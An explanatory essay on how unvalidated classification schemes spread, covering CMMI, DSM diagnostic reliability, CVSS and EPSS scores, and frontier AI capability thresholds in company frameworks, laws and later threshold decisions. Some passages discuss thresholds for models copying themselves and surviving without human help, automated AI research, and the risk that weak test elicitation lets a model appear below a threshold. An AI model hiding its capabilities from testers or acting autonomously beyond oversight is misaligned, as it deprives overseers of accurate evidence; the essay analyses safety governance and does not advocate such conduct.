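CMMI later passed from the SEI to a profit-making company, the CMMI Institute. In *US Requirement For Software Dev Certification Raises Questions*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, dcblogs asked why the government should require companies to pay the institute. The current version is 3.0, and the CMMI Institute tells officials to stop naming the original model in requests for bids. Full ratings now expire after three years. The Pentagon is also phasing in a separate scheme with numbered levels, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. NCMBC, a North Carolina business center, expects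 well over 100,000 companies to need Level 2 of that scheme. Lasrado (2018), in *Set-Theoretic Approach to Maturity Models*, lists weak theory, little validation and neglect of other routes to maturity among the standard criticisms of maturity models.

### The manual of mental disorders

American psychiatrists diagnose patients using the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). In the early 1970s, their diagnoses were notoriously unreliable. Psychiatrists in New York, for example, diagnosed schizophrenia far more readily than psychiatrists in London. Robert Spitzer, who led work on the third edition, DSM-III (1980), made reliability the priority. He and his colleagues replaced short descriptions, some based on psychoanalytic theory, with lists of symptoms and rules for counting them. They mostly left out causes.

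The current rule for major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. 227 combinations of symptoms meet this rule, and two people who each have five symptoms may share only one. Clinicians can apply such a rule consistently without knowing whether everyone who meets it has the same condition.

#### What the DSM-5 field trials found

Before publishing the fifth edition in 2013, the association tested how well clinicians agreed. At 11 medical centers in the United States and Canada, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, between four hours and two weeks apart, in their usual way, without a script. Darrel Regier and colleagues reported the results as kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

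| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, such as dementia | 0.78 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder, adults | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | about 0 |

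Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients to judge, the researchers rated 14 as good or very good, six as questionable and three as unacceptable. The figure for depression was especially awkward because depression is one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry.

The organizers had argued beforehand that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. They said that earlier trials had often used specially trained interviewers or carefully selected patients, and that many diagnoses in the rest of medicine are no more reliable under ordinary conditions. Spitzer and two colleagues objected to the lower standard. The organizers' point about the earlier trials is fair, so it is unsafe to conclude that reliability had fallen since 1980. But a diagnosis of depression still depended heavily on which clinician assessed the patient.

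#### Validity and the dimensional alternative

Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wrote in 2013 that the DSM was reliable but weak on validity, because its diagnoses rested on agreement about which symptoms go together and not on any laboratory measure. He announced that the institute would steer its research away from DSM categories. Two weeks later, he and the incoming president of the American Psychiatric Association issued a joint statement that the manual was still the best guide for diagnosing patients. The two positions are compatible because clinicians need shared names for their patients' conditions now, even if scientists who recruit only by those names may never discover that they divide patients badly.

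The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which researchers began developing in 2015, replaces categories with scores. Its developers use statistics to find which symptoms tend to occur together, then arrange them in a hierarchy from narrow symptoms up to broad spectra such as "internalizing", which includes depression and anxiety. Someone who would receive three overlapping DSM diagnoses instead gets a profile of related scores. One advantage, as with Myers-Briggs, is that continuous scores keep information that categories discard. Kristian Markon and colleagues pooled 58 studies in 2011 and found that continuous measures of mental disorder were 15% more reliable and 37% more valid than categories.

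Using HiTOP still requires cutoffs, since a doctor must decide whether to prescribe a drug and an insurer whether to pay for it. Critics also object that symptoms can occur together for many reasons, so the statistics may not reveal their causes. The latest edition of the manual, DSM-5-TR (2022), keeps the categories and leaves a partly dimensional model of personality disorders in a section for further study. The World Health Organization went further in ICD-11, replacing most of the separate personality disorders with a rating of severity.

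Insurers' forms, drug trials and decades of patient records use the psychiatric categories, which makes the whole scheme hard to replace. Individual categories are easier to change. Bowker and Star recall that American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder after direct lobbying by gay and lesbian advocates.

### Scoring flaws in software

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws in software from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Before the first version came out in 2005, software makers used their own labels, so a customer could not easily compare one company's "serious" flaw with another's.

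A rater answers a set of multiple-choice questions, and each answer has a number attached. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the affected component, the formulas are

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

C, I and A stand for the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or services. V is how the attacker reaches the system, X is how complex the attack is, P is what access the attacker needs beforehand, and U is whether a user must do something, such as click a link. The score is the sum of the two results, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

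Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw without a password or a victim's help, and doing so gives the attacker full control of the system. The damage values are then all 0.56, which makes the impact 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89, and the score is 9.8, or "critical". If a user has to click a link, the user-interaction value, U, drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score becomes 8.8, or "high".

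Jonathan Spring and colleagues at the SEI, which had produced the CMM, complained in 2018 that FIRST had never adequately justified this formula. Answers such as "low" and "high" have an order, but nobody had shown that the gaps between them are the sizes the formula assigns. Weinstein and colleagues had warned against averaging stage numbers for the same reason. Spring and colleagues also objected that organizations used the scores as measures of risk. A severe flaw that no attacker exploits may pose little risk, and FIRST's own guidance says that CVSS measures severity, not risk.

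#### Agreement between raters

In a study published in 2024, Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common kinds of flaws and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently. When 59 participants later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Pontus Johnson and colleagues, however, had compared the scores in five public databases and concluded in 2018 that most of them were trustworthy. The specialists who work for these databases may agree more than ordinary users do, but they may also have seen each other's scores.

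Disagreement over a flaw's score matters more once rules depend on it. Shops that accept payment cards must generally meet the card industry's security standard, under which an external scan fails if it finds a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher. A 2019 US government directive gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix those rated high. Under the bands in the example above, one answer about clicking a link would double the time allowed. The case for an imperfect shared scale is strong when security staff use it to describe flaws to each other, but weaker when a tenth of a point decides which flaws they must fix first.

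#### A score that can be wrong

FIRST also hosts the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train a statistical model on past attacks, then check its forecasts against the attacks that security sensors later record. In an example from October 2023, FIRST compared two rules for choosing which of 139,473 flaws to fix. Attackers targeted 3,852 of those flaws within the next 30 days.

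| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of targeted flaws caught | Share of fixes that were for targeted flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 63% | 65% |

The EPSS rule needed less than a twentieth of the work, but it missed more than a third of the targeted flaws. A team could catch more by lowering the 10% cutoff, but it would have more flaws to fix. CVSS does poorly here partly because FIRST did not design it to forecast attacks. EPSS has limits too, since sensors can miss carefully targeted attacks and a probability of attack doesn't measure how much damage would follow. The developers run most of the tests themselves, but FIRST publishes the scores daily, so outsiders with their own records of attacks can check them.

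For CVSS 4.0, released in November 2023, FIRST dropped the old formula, sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts compare the groups' severity. The origin of the new scores is therefore clearer, but they are based on expert judgment, not observed harm. Many organizations still use version 3.1. EPSS version 4 followed in March 2025.

### The adoption questions across the three cases

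Officials used CMM ratings in awarding contracts before there was much evidence about them, and CVSS spread before the main studies of whether raters agreed on its scores. The psychiatrists who developed DSM-III ran field trials before publishing it, but those trials tested reliability and left validity largely unresolved. EPSS is the exception among these schemes because its developers tested its forecasts from the beginning.

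The official documents contained caveats that were lost when the schemes were used. The SEI told evaluators not to base contract recommendations on grades, and FIRST warned that severity is not the same as risk. The introduction to DSM-IV cautioned readers not to assume that each disorder is a separate entity with absolute boundaries, but an insurance form with one box for a diagnosis leaves that caution out.

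The CMMI Institute earns money from appraisals and the psychiatric association from sales of its manual. FIRST provides CVSS for free, though companies sell products that report the scores. The sponsors also did much of the testing, but the psychiatric association published its poor results for depression, and the SEI admitted that it had little evidence.

Contracts or official rules helped entrench all three schemes, so the number of people who use them is a poor guide to how many find them accurate. Contrary evidence usually led to revision. The psychiatrists left out mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, which was new, so no patients, records or insurance codes depended on it. They kept major depression, which had all of these, and left its list of symptoms nearly unchanged.

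## How AI capability thresholds spread from one company to an industry and into law

AI capability thresholds spread much faster than the Capability Maturity Model, which took twelve years to get from its first questionnaire to a Pentagon memo on major programs. Anthropic published the first company policy based on capability thresholds in September 2023. Two years later, when eleven other companies also had frameworks, California passed a law requiring every large developer of frontier AI to publish a framework explaining its thresholds. The three companies that started the trend had described their first thresholds as speculative, exploratory or likely to change.

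### How a threshold is meant to work

A developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous without better protection, designs tests for that ability, and decides in advance what to do if a model passes them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, set out this idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). One of its examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It would also have to stop users from getting such help, and if it could not, it should not let anyone use the model, including its own staff.

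Models gain abilities during training, so a developer may pass a threshold before noticing. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) tried to prevent this with a safety buffer. It would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It aimed to make the tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. If the tests trigger at 1 unit and the danger begins at 6, a model at 0.99 units would not trigger them, but Anthropic would test it again at 3.96, before it became dangerous. This works only if the developer knows roughly where the danger begins, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

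A capability threshold may be only a convention, like a voting age, but its tests must still measure the right ability, and that ability must be related to harm.

### The three founding schemes

Anthropic published its policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's post. The two organizations had worked together, and Anthropic credited METR and the researcher Paul Christiano with the idea behind it. Anthropic classified a program that can only play chess as AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) and Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

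OpenAI followed on December 18, 2023, with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which acknowledged responsible scaling policies and urged other companies to adopt similar approaches. Google DeepMind came third, publishing its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* on May 17, 2024, and called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
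|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Catastrophic misuse; models that act and copy themselves on their own | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research |
| Levels | One ladder for the whole model, with levels 1 to 3 defined | Four in each area: low, medium, high and critical | Seven in all: one for autonomy and two for each other area |
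| Trigger | Warning signs in tests, run after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | The model's score in any one area | Early-warning tests, planned for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Consequence | Pause training until security is ready; no release until expert testers fail to get dangerous help | No release above medium and no further development above high, counting the effect of safeguards | A response plan; if safeguards are not ready, a halt or extra precautions |

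The schemes differ in substance as well as in labels. OpenAI applied its limits to the risk that remained after safeguards, so it could release a model with a dangerous ability if the safeguards brought its risk score down to medium. Anthropic assigned levels by underlying ability, because someone who stole a model could cheaply train its safeguards away. Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four levels of protection for released models, but put off matching them to its seven capability levels.

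OpenAI later cut its four levels to two in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

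### The comparison with laboratory biosafety levels

Anthropic modeled its levels loosely on the US government's four biosafety levels, which are sets of precautions for laboratories. Level 1 is for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, and staff need little more than a sink and standard lab practices. Level 4 is for Ebola and similar viruses, which staff handle in air-supplied suits or through gloves built into sealed cabinets. Microbes have a separate classification, called risk groups. Safety officers consider both the microbe and the planned work when they choose a laboratory's level, so the level does not always match the microbe's risk group.

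Anthropic at first used the same ASL numbers for both safeguards and models. It explained in a footnote that "ASL-3" mainly meant a set of safeguards, but allowed "ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model that needed them. Since October 2024, it has used ASL numbers only for safeguards and given the capability thresholds their own names, which is closer to how biosafety works.

The biosafety levels draw on long experience of laboratory infections. In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike counted 3,921 of them, fewer than a fifth linked to a known accident. Safety officers can use such records to see which microbes infect staff, and engineers can test whether a cabinet holds back airborne particles. But nobody counted how many people were exposed, so infection rates cannot be calculated from the records. Nor are the records evidence that four levels work better than three or five. The individual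 precautions are therefore better supported than the division into levels, as is also true of the Capability Maturity Model.

Anthropic itself pointed out one flaw in the analogy. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs were meant for AI systems that nobody had built, and the company compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". A laboratory can also look up a known microbe, but a developer must test each new model, and the result depends on how skillfully the testers draw out its abilities. Finally, because laboratories try to keep pathogens inside the building, biosafety offers a precedent for protecting a model from theft but very little guidance on safely selling access to it to millions of people.

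### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it had chosen them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

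The signatories could define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by where people would use the model, and they did not agree to use anyone's levels. Governments wanted more uniformity, and 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. All except Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA used capability thresholds. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. If testers don't try hard enough to do this, a model can appear to be below almost any threshold.

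Some of the borrowing is visible in the wording, as it was in the names of the upper needs in Maslow's pyramid. Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical, the same four words OpenAI used in 2023, and its definitions for weapons of mass destruction follow OpenAI's closely. In both schemes, a medium-rated model helps existing experts create a known threat. Amazon's term, "Critical Capability Thresholds", differs by one word from Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Anthropic introduced its risks in 2023 with "our current understanding suggests at least two", and the start-up Magic later introduced its own with the same phrase, with "four" in place of "two". OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes that its 2025 reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing risks.

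Later adopters also made changes. Meta began with catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, and worked back to the abilities that would make them possible. xAI and Magic relied more on benchmark scores. Cohere focused on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

### What each law requires

The European Union's AI Act obliges companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office and define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The passage METR quotes requires the tiers to be measurable and based on model capabilities, though companies may add other measures. At least one tier must be one the model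 has not yet reached. Within these requirements, companies choose the threshold for each tier.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as the successor to a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Under California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so developers can choose how many tiers to use. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of its own framework.

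New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law because lawmakers amended it to match. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the condition that they would do so. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* reports that both states require large developers to publish frameworks explaining their approach to thresholds. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that it also gives a new state office the power to make rules, so New York could add more specific requirements later.

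Neither state has written ASLs, High and Critical, or Critical Capability Levels into its law. A company could set its thresholds much too high and still meet the requirement to publish them. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI's framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A threshold that suits OpenAI's definition may therefore be too high for California's.

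SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If companies adopt thresholds because their competitors have them, the resulting consensus gains some legal standing without anyone having tested the thresholds.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment.

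| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close many of the gaps without new science. Scores on thresholds were particularly poor. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

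The scores measure how completely a company has described its process, but as Stelling and colleagues say, they do not show whether its thresholds track risk. A company could score well with thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promises it does not keep. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. A company with good private practices but a document with little detail would score too low.

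The scoring scheme is itself largely unvalidated. The researchers reviewed each other's scores and discussed them until few disagreements remained, which improves consistency but does not show how often independent scorers would agree. AI Lab Watch's assessment gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, partly because they looked only at the frameworks. The researchers are also not entirely independent. Their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and one of them led the earlier paper that supplied the criteria. They disclosed the work for G42 and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the scoring.

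### The case for acting before validation

Developers argue that they cannot wait for the kind of evidence biosafety officers have, because the accidents that would supply it might kill thousands of people. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that models at the time could not yet pose these risks and that Google DeepMind wanted to be ready before they could. Anthropic defined only the next level or two because it expected that definitions of all the levels would not hold up over time.

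METR also argued that thresholds should appeal both to people who fear AI and to people who think the fears are overblown, because if the tests are accurate, development will stop only when dangerous abilities appear. Voluntary policies would also let companies practice before governments wrote binding rules. The argument about broad appeal depends heavily on accurate tests, and METR warned that the science was very new. It was not sure anyone could build tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

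Other industries offer some support for setting thresholds early. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports on a workshop of experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power. American aviation regulators limit the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per hour of flight. Some participants said that AI is too new and changeable for such figures, and others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start with rough thresholds but a weaker reason to rely on them, because regulators in those industries had failures and near misses to help them correct their estimates.

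The case for acting early is strongest if a poor threshold is better than none. It probably is when the alternative is a company deciding what counts as dangerous after spending a large amount to train a model. But a threshold that is too high could reassure people who would otherwise have looked more closely.

### Copying and independent judgment

A company may publish a framework because it has thought about the idea and expects it to help, or because governments and competitors expect one. There is evidence of both.

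The timing suggests outside pressure. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month the pledge was due. A company that publishes to meet a deadline may still believe in the idea, but many companies also gave little reason for their choices. Nine of the twelve monitor between two and four areas of risk, and Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 gave more than a minimal explanation of what they had left out. Participants in the OECD workshop noticed that companies kept choosing similar risks, and they warned against groupthink.

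Persuasion is a clearer case of legal pressure. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it would handle such risks in other ways. A year later, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework to meet California and EU requirements. This one covers "harmful manipulation", which is among the specified risks in the EU's Code. The Preparedness Framework remained the company's main policy.

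Companies also seem to have used their own judgment. The first three adopted thresholds before any law required them. Google DeepMind's researchers had already built tests for dangerous abilities and tried them on the company's models, and OpenAI published a reason for each of its original levels. Cohere declined to cover autonomy risks because it thought the studies behind them were methodologically immature. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Companies that were only imitating each other would be unlikely to disagree like this. Their lists could also overlap because they shared evidence and advisers.

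The founders, at least, seem to have adopted thresholds because they found the argument for them convincing. They could not have relied on test results, because no one had studied whether crossing a threshold predicted harm.

### Adoption questions 1 to 4

Companies and governments took up capability thresholds before anyone had validated them. Before Anthropic published its AI Safety Levels, it tested a model similar to Claude 2 and judged the model to be below ASL-3. This test applied the levels to the model without checking whether the levels were valid. Just eight months after Anthropic published the levels, sixteen companies had promised to set thresholds.

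Some caveats faded over time. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" in 2023, but said its 2025 version had "thresholds we can measure". METR had designed its idea as a first step for companies rather than policymakers. In October 2023 it revised its post after readers worried that it was offering company policies as a substitute for regulation. Lawmakers adopted the idea anyway, but they kept some of the original caution by letting companies set the thresholds.

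Developers gain the most, because they can show customers and governments that they take severe risks seriously, and those who publish early can influence the rules for everyone. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it aims to set an industry standard and hopes the policy may inform regulation. Developers also choose most of the tests and decide whether their own models have passed. However, a strict threshold can delay a developer's product. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity.

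Law now helps keep frameworks in use, but companies are less locked in than users of the Capability Maturity Model were. A company in California can change its thresholds if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the same law can penalize a company for breaking a precise promise, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

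## What happened when AI models approached the thresholds

By 2025 the most capable AI models were close enough to several thresholds that developers had to decide whether the models had crossed them. These decisions tested the schemes. If a threshold works, people who look at the same evidence should usually agree about whether a model has reached it, and stronger safeguards should be ready when it does. Anthropic and OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards, but they often struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

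### Anthropic's early corrections

Anthropic began changing its levels before any of its models needed ASL-3 safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes in a log at the end. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. It had chosen that trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and had since decided that models with that degree of ability did not need such strong safeguards. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

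In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might, for example, be close to replacing a junior researcher but of little use to someone making a weapon. Such a model fits poorly on a single scale like Anthropic's numbered levels, which had suggested that dangerous abilities would arrive together.

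### Biology tests that stopped settling the question

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come near a threshold, but the company could not say whether they had passed it. In those cases it put the safeguards in place as a precaution.

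Anthropic's main example was biology. A model that fails quick tests of biological knowledge is unlikely to help an attacker much. Once models pass most of the tests, a developer can no longer use the results to argue that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, which the tests don't measure. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

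It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. A trial that fits this description, published the same month by the research group Active Site, shows how a large trial can leave the question open. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

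On the individual tasks, however, the AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

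A larger trial would narrow that range, but it would not settle the classification by itself. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and the policy does not specify how large an improvement counts as significant. Trials are also slow, and Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Even a clear result would therefore apply to a model that newer ones had already surpassed.

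### How the AI research threshold changed

In October 2024, Anthropic added a separate threshold for models that can do AI research, because such models could make every other danger arrive sooner. It has reworded the threshold several times since.

| Date | What would count as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two separate thresholds. At the lower one, a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. At the higher one, it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. |
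| February 2026 | A single threshold, at which a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. |
| April 2026 | Still a single threshold, but Anthropic changed how it would judge whether a model had reached it. It called the changes mostly clarifications, though some were substantive. |
| July 2026 | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in a way that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. |

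The February revision removed the threshold based on an entry-level researcher, the easier to reach of the two from March. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that Anthropic had promised that at this threshold it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In version 3, Anthropic dropped that commitment and only recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument at the new threshold.

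If computing power grew at its normal rate, the doubling in the July version would require three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, or 3 × 3 × 3.

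Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to speed up even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, tripling the rate of progress would take nine times the labor. Cotra's range is about four to nine times, rising later as good ideas become harder to find. Under these assumptions, a company could double its researchers' output with AI and still be well short of the threshold.

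In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not count as reached if AI merely kept progress from slowing down. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools but holds steady with them, AI is doubling the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened, but this would not count. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of AI improving itself at an accelerating pace, and it admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

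People often discover what is unclear in a definition only when they try to apply it, so repeated rewording is not a sign of bad faith. But a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it also has a chance to move it. Removing the entry-level researcher from the threshold made it harder to reach, and the July ruling excluded a case that some readers would have counted.

### Disagreement about the same evidence

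In its first risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its second report that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. But in the private version, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

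METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

METR also spent months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the published version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

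Much of this disagreement arises because the threshold falls within the range of an uncertain estimate. Like a Myers-Briggs score near the midpoint, an estimate close to 2 with a range from 1.3 to 3 could easily fall on either side. Besides the rate, Anthropic must judge which earlier period was free of significant AI help, how much of the speedup AI caused, and whether the acceleration will continue. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had produced the speedup in 2025, but it thought its models had become a key reason why the faster pace continued.

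Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even METR and Anthropic researchers who saw that evidence were very unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### What Anthropic classified in November

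On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the amendment with earlier versions of the prospectus. In October, Anthropic had written that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of what it had observed in current models.

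Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 was dated the day before. In it, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all the company's researchers.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The July wording allows for this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Including forecasts makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already done by the time the progress shows up in test results. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened.

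In 2023 Anthropic sorted models into levels, and another tester with access to a model could in principle repeat the tests. In November 2026 it instead classified its own expected rate of progress. It did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models are among the material it would not let METR publish.

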